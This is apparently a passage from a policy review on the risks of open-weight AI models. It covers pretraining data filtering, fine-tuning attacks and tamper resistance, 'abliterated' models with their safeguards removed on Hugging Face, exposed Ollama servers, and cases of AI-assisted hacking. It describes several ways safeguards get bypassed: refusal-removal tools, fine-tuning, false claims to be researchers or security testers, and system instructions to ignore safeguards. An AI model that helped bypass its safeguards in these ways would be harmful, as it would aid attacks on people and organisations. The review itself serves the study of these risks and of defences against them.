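Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge largely intact, so a little further training can bring the dangerous answers back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning dangerous biology in the first place. EleutherAI, a research group, and AISI did most of the work.

The researchers used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons, then searched the training data for those terms. More than 90 per cent of the training documents contained few or none of these terms and were kept. The strict version of the filter removed the rest, including many harmless documents. A milder version added a small classifier in the last stage of training to read the flagged documents and restore those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per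 cent of the computing power used for training.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. It tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this benchmark, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology.

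They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter was designed to remove. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training.

One of those protections was circuit breaking, which scrambles how a model processes harmful topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it, but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A deployer can therefore damage a safeguard by accident while adapting a model for an innocent purpose, and filtering seems to prevent that.

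The protection against a deliberate attacker is more modest than "10,000 steps" suggests, since the attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anybody who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, and think good training data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. It is unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

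Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models then answered well. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such an attack offers limited help, because a person who can search for the right paper could read it themselves. Casper and colleagues are less sure. They note that human experts search better than novices and that models with expert knowledge may likewise search better than models without it, though they knew of no direct test on large models. The gpt-oss experiment gives some reason for concern. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their model's improvement in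 biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing, and filtering does not prevent a model from using what it finds on the web.

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. This had little measurable effect, as gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without the same reduction. The most likely explanation is that half of a large collection still contains most of the facts. Casper and colleagues more cautiously conclude that results depend on how a developer filters, and note that model cards rarely give enough detail for outsiders to compare methods.

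Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have not consistently been harder to make toxic, probably because insulting someone takes little specialised knowledge. Hacking poses a different problem because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a filter could weaken both.

### Newer results

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weaker than other open models of their size, so it was unclear whether filtering would work at larger scales. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) offers some encouragement. The models it covers were trained on protein sequences instead of text and had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. In all but the smallest, removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but not at other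 proteins. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models. But even the largest had fewer than half as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*, and a chatbot can learn about viruses from many kinds of text.

Claims about tamper resistance are also hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in which each study chooses its own attacks and measures. It introduces a common set of nine attacks and tests 21 open-weight models against them. A defence that does well in its developers' own tests may do worse against attacks they did not choose. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked protections added after training, even the best failed within several hundred steps.

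OpenAI's general approach has gained support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that assessing an open-weight model's worst-case risk requires analysing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. There is less agreement on how much risk should stop a release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, notes that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. It argues that the level that triggers extra precautions should be lower for open models, because the developer cannot add safeguards once the weights are out. OpenAI applied the same High level to gpt-oss as to its closed models.

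### Tracing copies after release

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Most concern what a developer does before full release, such as filtering data, training models to resist tampering, testing them and widening access in stages. Four bear directly on oversight after release.

One is how to put a durable watermark in a model's weights. Some methods teach the model an unusual response that identifies it, while others add a faint pattern to the weights. A watermark added while the model generates text is less useful here, because whoever runs the model can switch it off. Watermarks in the weights are harder to remove, but common changes such as fine-tuning, compression or merging two models can make some of them undetectable. An attacker can also train a new model to imitate the old one's answers (distillation), and the watermark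 may not carry over.

Tracing the ancestry of a model that has no watermark is another problem. Researchers can already test whether two sets of weights were trained independently, and this takes little computing power. But mapping a platform the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models could arrive each day. Existing methods also work poorly when a model has several parents or when someone has deliberately disguised its origin.

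Developers might instead prove how they trained a model. They could in principle use cryptographic methods to show that they had excluded certain data without revealing the rest, and a hosting platform could check the proof before accepting the model. For large models, this still takes far too much computation, and Casper and colleagues expect the technique to be useful only in niche cases.

The remaining problem is that hosting platforms would need to test thousands of modified models to find those that break their rules. Tampering tests are especially expensive because each one involves training the model again. Records of which model each upload was derived from could help platforms identify variants of a model already known to be dangerous.

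These tools would have been useful on Civitai and Hugging Face, where uploaders moved banned models from one site to another. They might also let a critic establish that a commercial service runs on a modified copy of gpt-oss and then question the company behind it. They are much less useful for private copies, because an investigator needs access to a model or its output to trace it. In October 2025, none of the ten language-model reports that Casper and colleagues surveyed mentioned tracing methods.

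## Hugging Face and the models with safeguards removed

The stripped versions of gpt-oss joined many other models with their safeguards removed. People can remove the refusals from most open-weight models, and they publish the results mainly on Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that ...*, reports that in July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". The "heretic" tag comes from Heretic, a free program that automates the removal.

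### Counting the models and their downloads

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives the most detailed early count of models with safeguards removed. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts, out of more than two million models on the site. The keywords included "roleplay", so the total probably contains some fiction-writing models whose safeguards were never removed. It also misses modified models whose names, tags and descriptions contain none of the keywords.

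To check that the labels were accurate, Sokhansanj ran 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, such as for election disinformation or criminal instructions. Almost all were plain requests with no attempt to trick the model. The unmodified models complied with 19.2 per cent of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0 per cent. Small models sometimes complied as often as models five times their size. The test measured willingness to answer and counted partial answers as compliance, so a model could score highly while giving useless advice.

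The 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model small enough to run on a home computer, had 38.4 million on its own. There are also more downloads than users, because someone who starts a fresh cloud machine each day may download the same file each time.

Sokhansanj found that monthly additions grew fastest in late 2024 and slowed by the summer of 2025, but the slowdown didn't last. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, separates original stripped models from the compressed copies others make of them. In the 22 months before Heretic appeared in November 2025, uploaders published about 89 originals a month. In the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

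| Source | Period | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Language models matching keywords, copies included | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, and some merged models and datasets | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three kinds of tag | More than 6,500 |

The lower figure for July 2026 covers a narrower category, so it doesn't show a decline. The 10a Labs total also depends on a language model's sorting of the repositories, which no human checked for accuracy.

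All three counts give a small chatbot the same weight as a model that can plan a network intrusion. 10a Labs found that 41 per cent of the repositories held models with three to eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards unlocks more dangerous ability in larger models. A few dozen copies of the best open-weight models with their safeguards removed could therefore pose more risk than the thousands of others combined.

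### Many producers, few suppliers

Downloads are far more concentrated than production. In Sokhansanj's data, one account supplied more than a fifth of the recorded downloads, five accounts supplied 60.6 per cent, and 20 accounts supplied 85.8 per cent.

10a Labs found the same pattern in the copying. Most producers (61 per cent) had published only one model with its safeguards removed. People who want to run a model at home usually need a compressed version, and three accounts had made 52 per cent of those. The largest of these accounts takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussion threads. Only 24 per cent of producers also compressed models, so the people who remove safeguards and the people who compress models are mostly different, and they don't need to coordinate.

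This arrangement makes stripped models hard to remove. The average original has 2.4 compressed copies, usually on other people's accounts, and these remain when the original is deleted. One of the three large copying accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 compressed models it had published, but 10a Labs says that copies remain in circulation.

Some of those copies reach users through Ollama, a program that runs models on a user's own computer and has its own model library. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended stripped models. Of these, 43 per cent mentioned Ollama in their instructions and 14 per cent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models powered 30 per cent of the applications, largely because Ollama's library offered it by default.

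New applications built on stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before Heretic increased the supply of these models, at about the time Ollama became easy to use. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that convenience affects how many people build on stripped models, and a platform can make them less convenient to use.

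10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve good or bad ends. Most seem to have attracted little interest. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or seven each on average.

### What the models will answer

Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, published a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The organisation had listed 152 ways terrorists might misuse AI, and the pilot covered 26. Testers asked each question once, in text, without following up or trying to get round a refusal.

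Two of the open-weight models were versions with their safeguards removed that anyone could download. One complied with 89 per cent of the requests and the other with all of them.

Models in general refused outright only 57 per cent of the time, and in another 15 per cent of cases they objected to the request and then answered it in full. They complied 17 per cent of the time when testers stated a harmful purpose, and 42 per cent when testers presented themselves as researchers and asked for the same thing. Results did not depend mainly on whether a model was open or closed. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, did best, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind.

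These figures complicate the claim that stripped models add a great deal of risk. Someone willing to lie about being a researcher can already get a good deal of help from ordinary models, so stripped models should be compared with that baseline. The single-question design also makes ordinary models look safer than they are, because a persistent user would get some of them to answer eventually, while a model that already answers everything can't become more permissive. The practical gap is probably narrower than the scores suggest. However, a closed service can still notice a persistent user and close the account, which nobody can do with a private copy.

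Two models with their safeguards removed are too few to represent thousands, and a firm comparison between open and closed models would need more than four closed ones. A model's compliance is also weak evidence that its answer would work. Removing refusals can make a model worse at other things, and a confident but wrong answer about explosives is of little use to a terrorist.

### What Hugging Face prohibits and what it removes

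Hugging Face's content policy forbids content designed to damage or break into computers, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an analysis by a site that tracks companies' terms, uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk before they publish anything that could be used to generate child abuse or pro-terrorist material. Someone who has deliberately removed a model's refusals and added nothing in their place seems not to have met this duty.

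Hugging Face can also act against models that fit none of its listed categories. According to ConductAtlas, the company decides these cases individually and its policy gives no criteria for them. Hugging Face therefore has all the authority it needs, but uploaders and critics cannot predict how it will use that authority.

The word "designed" matters because, as Stokel-Walker points out, removing a model's safeguards does not necessarily mean designing it for attacks. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, whose purpose was clear because its uploader marketed it for offensive hacking. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, can build working cyberattacks on its own, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

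In November the same uploader was still offering another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, this one without the offensive label. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Other accounts openly advertised models for offensive use, and the makers of one said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one such model and left the others.

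An uploader can easily satisfy a rule about how a model is advertised by renaming the file. Hugging Face apparently didn't apply even that rule consistently. It handled the deepfake models similarly, deleting some of the files that journalists had pointed out but leaving many of the uploaders on the platform.

Stripped copies are also only part of the problem with GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, used simple techniques to get past the original model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. A stripped copy adds less risk when the original's safeguards are this easy to bypass. If Hugging Face removed every stripped version but kept the original, attackers would lose little more than some convenience.

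Hugging Face can inspect files at scale. It works with a company called Protect AI, which scans models for malicious code and shows users the results, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. These scans protect users from viruses hidden in the files they download, but they don't protect the people whom a user might harm with the model.

### A new owner

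Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips that AI models run on, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). In Huang (2026), *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips.

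Nvidia has conflicting incentives. It sells more chips when more people run models, and Huang has campaigned publicly for open weights. But because of its size, it has more to lose from a lawsuit or a scandal than Hugging Face has had so far, and it can afford far more moderators.

*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a US Justice Department inquiry into whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. The inquiry is about competition, but that control also matters for safety. Hugging Face can slow the spread of models with safeguards removed because so many people depend on its site, and that dependence also gives its owner power. Anyone who supports open weights as a way to disperse power has reason to be uneasy about asking such a company to decide what others may download.

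### The defence of stripped models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, calls refusal training "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that removing it only turns a model "into an answering machine". He also says most demand for these models comes from legitimate research, according to a report from Taipei, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026).

Nobody can check that claim properly. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, explains that the models run on people's own machines and that evidence of how people use them is mostly anecdotal. Some users on X say they generate pornography, and one person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives. The 10a Labs survey doesn't settle the question either, because 37 per cent of the applications were general chatbots and 16 per cent were cybersecurity tools, which people may use to defend systems or to steal.

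The argument from security work has wider support. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that free distribution makes these models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". But 何 reports that Woodward also considers them effective for professionals who investigate software flaws. A model that refuses to discuss how an attack works is not much help to somebody trying to stop it. Hugging Face's own staff had a similar problem when commercial models failed them during their analysis of a break-in that July, according to Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*. Their experience is a good reason to let defenders run an open-weight model themselves, but a weaker reason to give everybody a version that refuses nothing, since a security team could remove the safeguards from its own copy.

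Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, especially because publishers lose control of a model once they release it. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research with colleagues laid the scientific basis for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He said he would like researchers to look for a way to let people customise a model without removing nearly all of its limits. Such a method would suit a doctor or a security analyst who finds one kind of refusal obstructive, but it would not stop anyone from removing the other limits.

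### What duties could achieve

Nobody can supervise everyone who runs a model with its safeguards removed. But 20 accounts supply most of the downloads, and a platform could review those accounts in a week or two. A regulator therefore has far fewer parties to oversee than the argument about many deployers implies.

Sokhansanj and 10a Labs draw different conclusions from this. Sokhansanj doubts that central control of distribution can work in such a decentralised system and would rather track who publishes and uses the models. 10a Labs calls the accounts that compress and copy models the narrowest point in the supply, where a change would have the most effect. Both are partly right, because closing the busiest accounts would make stripped models harder to find for a while, but compressing a model is largely automated and somebody else could take it over. Some of these accounts also publish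 many harmless models. Stripped models were only 6 per cent of the output of one of the three largest, so closing it would delete thousands of ordinary models.

A more modest duty would be to make copies of a model at least as hard to download as the original. Some developers require users to log in to download a model, and Sokhansanj notes that copies on other people's accounts often drop this requirement. Restoring it would require no judgement about anyone's intentions. Making an account takes a minute, so the requirement would stop almost no one who was determined. But it would leave a record, and the offenders the IWF observed avoided services that kept records.

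Platforms could also test whether the models they host refuse unsafe requests. This is much cheaper than a tampering test; Sokhansanj ran all 25 models on one rented machine. A low refusal rate should not by itself lead to removal, because these models have legitimate uses, but platforms could look more closely when the underlying model is also capable of serious harm. They would then focus on models like GLM-5.3 rather than thousands of small chatbots.

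All of these measures add friction, which mainly deters people who would not remove the refusals themselves. Woodward says that determined criminals can do that work, but that offering the finished product to everyone is different. Heretic has weakened this distinction by reducing the skill needed to remove refusals. Cost is still a serious obstacle for the largest models, which run on hardware that few individuals own.

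That cost gives inference providers a role, though few seem to have offered stripped models. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Venice.ai is an exception. 10a Labs reports that the company commissioned a stripped model and sells access to several, starting at 20 cents per million input tokens. At least one of the 77 GitHub projects that used Venice.ai's service or the commissioned model was an imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot made for criminals.

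Tech Against Terrorism wants inference providers to carry out proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. This seems the most practical of the proposed duties, because it falls on identifiable companies with bank accounts and customer records. But the checks could miss customers who rent a bare server and load a model onto it themselves, since the company that owns the server may never know which model it is. Tech Against Terrorism also warns that somebody could offer a stripped frontier model as a paid service from a country that doesn't object, so that users would need no skill or hardware of their own.

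The same organisation asks developers to try removing the refusals from their own models before release and to publish the results. It says it knows of no major open-weight release that has done this, which overlooks OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues also consider worst-case testing of a maliciously retrained model necessary before open release. They say that once the weights are out, checking customers and monitoring use depend mainly on hosting platforms and downstream deployers. Z.ai co-wrote their framework, and a developer that has published a model with weak safeguards has an interest in making others responsible for policing it. The framework leaves open who is responsible for harmful modifications. Until a law settles this, a developer can blame the person who removed the safeguards, that person can blame the user, and the platform can say that it only hosts files.

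## Self-hosted models and the record of attacks

Nobody knows how many people run open-weight models on their own machines, because a properly configured private copy can't be detected from outside. Researchers can count some of the misconfigured copies, which respond to anyone who contacts them over the internet.

### Servers open to strangers

The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days searching for such machines by looking for Ollama, the program through which many stripped models reach home users. They published the results in January 2026. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. About 30 per cent of the hosts were in China and 20 per cent in the United States, according to a Reuters report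 carried by Carrier Management (2026).

The total is cumulative, and far fewer machines were online at any one time. The researchers saw 36 per cent of the hosts only once. Another 13 per cent, about 23,000 machines, produced three-quarters of the observations, and that number better indicates how many servers a stranger could count on finding. Both counts exclude everyone who kept Ollama's default setting or used another program. The survey is therefore little help in estimating the total number of deployers, and it over-represents careless ones, because a careful owner would not have appeared in it.

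More than 48 per cent of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. At least 201 hosts, about 0.1 per cent of the total, used a standard set of instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, but the researchers could read the instructions for only about a quarter of the models. Using a much looser test, they judged that 7.5 per cent of the instructions they could read might enable harmful activity. The count of 201 also leaves out any host whose model had stopped refusing requests because its weights were changed, since such a model needs no special instructions.

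An exposed server is usually a sign of carelessness, since a criminal has little reason to let strangers use his equipment. The owner may only have wanted to reach a home computer from the office. SentinelOne describes how strangers could misuse such a server. They could generate spam and phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity, ask the model to summarize company files if it has access to them, or route attacks through a home connection so that the traffic seems to come from an ordinary household.

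Attackers are already looking for self-hosted AI servers. The security firm GreyNoise set up decoy AI servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). Analysts thought the attackers were mainly mapping targets for later attacks.

Careless deployers who leave servers exposed give attackers computing power and cover, although the argument about many deployers treats the two groups as separate sources of risk. Someone who hijacks an exposed server can use an open-weight model without owning suitable hardware or opening an account. The models available this way are mostly modest, however. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is enough for writing phishing messages but well short of the best open-weight models. SentinelOne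 singles out 5,000 hosts that combined high capability with an average uptime of 87 per cent, and these are probably the most useful to an attacker.

Some of this is fairly easy to correct. Large cloud companies host 32 per cent of the exposed servers and can warn a customer or switch a machine off. Another 32 per cent are on telecom and residential networks, where SentinelOne says such powers often don't exist. SentinelOne could not classify between 16 and 19 per cent of the hosts, depending on the method. Ollama could also require a password whenever a user opens the program to the internet, which would take action by one developer instead of thousands of owners. A determined user could get round the requirement, but most careless ones would not try.

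The survey also suggests that deployers might not fail independently. The hosts were spread across more than 4,000 networks, but the same three model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, were the top three by every measure the researchers used, and 48 per cent of hosts had a model in the same compressed format. A flaw in that format could affect many of them at once.

### Popular models and independent deployers

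Figures on the use of open-weight models are easy to mistake for figures on self-hosting. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that seven of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, as Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

OpenRouter passes each request to an inference provider, so the customer never holds the weights and the provider can monitor use. Mozilla's finding shows that Chinese open-weight models are popular with customers of one large marketplace, but it does not measure how many people run them privately. It also excludes people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly.

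SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that, of 1,494 developers adding AI to their applications, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. Of those using open models, 51 per cent ran them in a finished product, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. So about 40 per cent of all the developers surveyed ran open models in production, and about 45 per cent ran closed ones. Some may have used open models through an inference provider rather than hosting them themselves.

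Deployment, maintenance and updates were among the developers' most common complaints about open models, while few complained about performance. This matters for oversight because a developer who finds updating a burden may keep running an old version after others have fixed its faults. The burden also pushes people towards inference providers.

The 200 most popular models on Hugging Face, 0.01 per cent of those on the site, account for 49.6 per cent of downloads (Hugging Face, 2026). More than 30 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts there. These firms have lawyers, customers and reputations to protect, so many of the deployers that open release creates are not weakly supervised. No survey shows how many of the other deployers are weakly supervised.

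### Attacks with closed models

The most detailed accounts of AI-assisted hacking concern closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped an espionage campaign run largely by its model Claude. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work independently. The attackers got past its safeguards by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences.

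Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

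Anthropic says it disrupted these operations, but in several cases only after the attackers had stolen data. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters also used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Monitoring is harder when the account belongs to a legitimate customer. However, the attackers used Anthropic's less capable models, and the company found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. A developer can maintain stronger safeguards on its more capable models only while it controls access to them.

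Other companies' closed models have also been misused. OECD's *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* (2026) collects news coverage of a February OpenAI report on operations against dissidents and Taiwan. The same month, Google described malware that called Gemini models to write code while it ran, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026).

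### Attacks with open-weight models

Malware has used open-weight models in the same way. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved from using AI as a productivity tool to building it into malware. For example, Google found the Russian government-backed group APT28 using malware called PROMPTSTEAL in June 2025. The program posed as an image generator while sending requests to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which wrote the commands for stealing documents and data.

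PROMPTSTEAL reached the model through Hugging Face's API, so APT28 did not need to host it. A service operator could in principle have noticed and blocked the requests, as Google could with Gemini. The attack used an open-weight model, but it did not involve a private copy running without oversight.

A case from 2026 is harder to classify. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who sent orders through the messaging app Telegram to a DeepSeek model, which then searched for targets and attack tools and launched attacks without further instructions. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that three attacks the AI attempted on its own failed because the targets required a login or had disabled the vulnerable feature. The hacker did better by hand, stealing data through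 one flaw and running commands through another, but never fully compromised a target.

The hacker had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models and tested coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. A ban from either company would have made little difference to someone with so many alternatives. Poireault does not say whether the DeepSeek model ran on the hacker's own equipment or on a hosted service.

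TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, says that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for developing malware, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). TeamT5 thinks DeepSeek is popular with these groups because it performs well and they can customise it. But its researchers could not always tell which model a group had used, and the rise in attacks may also have had causes other than AI.

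| Case | Model | Where the model ran | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude (closed) | Developer's service | Developer's investigation |
| Russian espionage group, 2026 | Claude (closed) | Developer's service | Developer's investigation |
| PROMPTSTEAL, 2025 | Qwen (open-weight) | Hosted service | Malware analysis |
| Chinese-speaking hacker, 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek (open-weight) | Not stated | The hacker's exposed files |
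| Chinese state-affiliated groups, 2026 | DeepSeek and others (open-weight) | Not established | Security firm's research |

There is good evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but much less that they run them on their own hardware. State-backed groups have also chosen Claude when they could have run DeepSeek where no American company would see them. Presumably they thought Claude was better by enough to justify the risk of being detected, or they expected to go unnoticed. The first reason weakens as open-weight models get closer to Claude in capability.

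After Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 in 2026, criminal hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could talk it into hacking tasks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Some told it that they wanted to protect their company from attack. These tricks got around the safeguards without altering the weights, so they are not evidence that the hackers had private copies. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-made malware seen in real attacks was still poor. Later models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have shown greater ability in laboratory tests, but that does not establish that attackers are using them.

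### Terrorism and mass violence

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism (2026) had counted more than 30 publicly known cases where an AI tool gave practical help to terrorists, violent extremists or other perpetrators of mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, though those deaths might have happened without AI.

The organisation doesn't divide these totals between open-weight and closed models, so they are not evidence that open release caused the deaths. Two well-known attacks involved ChatGPT. In one, the suspect in the 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas reportedly used it to look up explosives and ammunition. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 886*, the answers were general and available elsewhere, which suggests that ChatGPT added little risk.

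The second case is more troubling for those who rely on closed developers to monitor their users. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said that the suspect had earlier described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. According to the AI Incident Database, the company's systems flagged the chats, staff reviewed them and OpenAI banned the account. It did not tell the police until after the attack, because it had seen no credible and imminent threat. If the suspect had used a self-hosted model, no developer would have flagged the chats, but OpenAI's flag did not prevent the shooting.

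### Why a count of known cases misleads

Closed developers can search their logs for misuse and publish what they find. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 after automated systems and investigators found them breaking its rules on cyber activity. Nobody can produce a similar figure for private copies of DeepSeek. But a rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection, and the developer decides which cases to describe. Anthropic says it chose its September cases because they were notable rather than typical.

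The number of known cases depends on how often misuse happens and how often somebody discovers it. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers carry out 40 operations with closed models and 60 with private copies of open ones. If investigators discover half of the first group and a twentieth of the second, the public record will contain 20 closed cases and three open ones, although attackers used open models more often. The same record could also appear if misuse of closed models were far more common, so nobody can tell which kind is more common without knowing the two discovery rates.

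Gaps in the record do not justify critics of open release in assuming a large hidden total of attacks. Companies that run closed models also miss some misuse, and outsiders cannot check how much. Analysts may also be too quick to name DeepSeek as the model used when the attackers are Chinese, because they know it is popular in China. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Anthropic says that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because individuals can now run operations that once needed a skilled team.

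Evidence from victims depends less on who runs the model. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on data from Gemini and on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, a Google subsidiary. But a victim's network usually contains traces of what the attacker did, not of the model that helped plan the attack. Microsoft reported in July 2026 on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks by the Russian group that Anthropic was tracking. Anthropic could also describe how the group had used Claude, because the requests had passed through its service.

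### Evidence that would settle more

Seized devices would probably be the most informative source, since they can contain model files, software settings and conversations. Unit 42 obtained similar evidence when the hacker's AI agent accidentally started a file server in its home directory, which let investigators read its configuration files and the instructions it had received, according to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*. Police who seize a computer could routinely record which model they find and whether someone has removed its safeguards. Their sample would still over-represent careless people, because they are more likely to be caught.

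Malware analysis works well when a program contacts a model during an attack, because analysts can find the address it calls. Such analysis exposed PROMPTSTEAL's use of Qwen. It is much less useful when an attacker asks a model for ordinary code beforehand and puts only that code into the malware.

Criminal forums can show which models people prefer and why. The IWF's analysts relied on these forums to study child abuse imagery, so the evidence of private use is much better for that imagery than for hacking. But people boast on forums, and government hackers have little reason to discuss their tools there. Decoy servers could fill part of the gap by recording what intruders ask a hijacked model to do.

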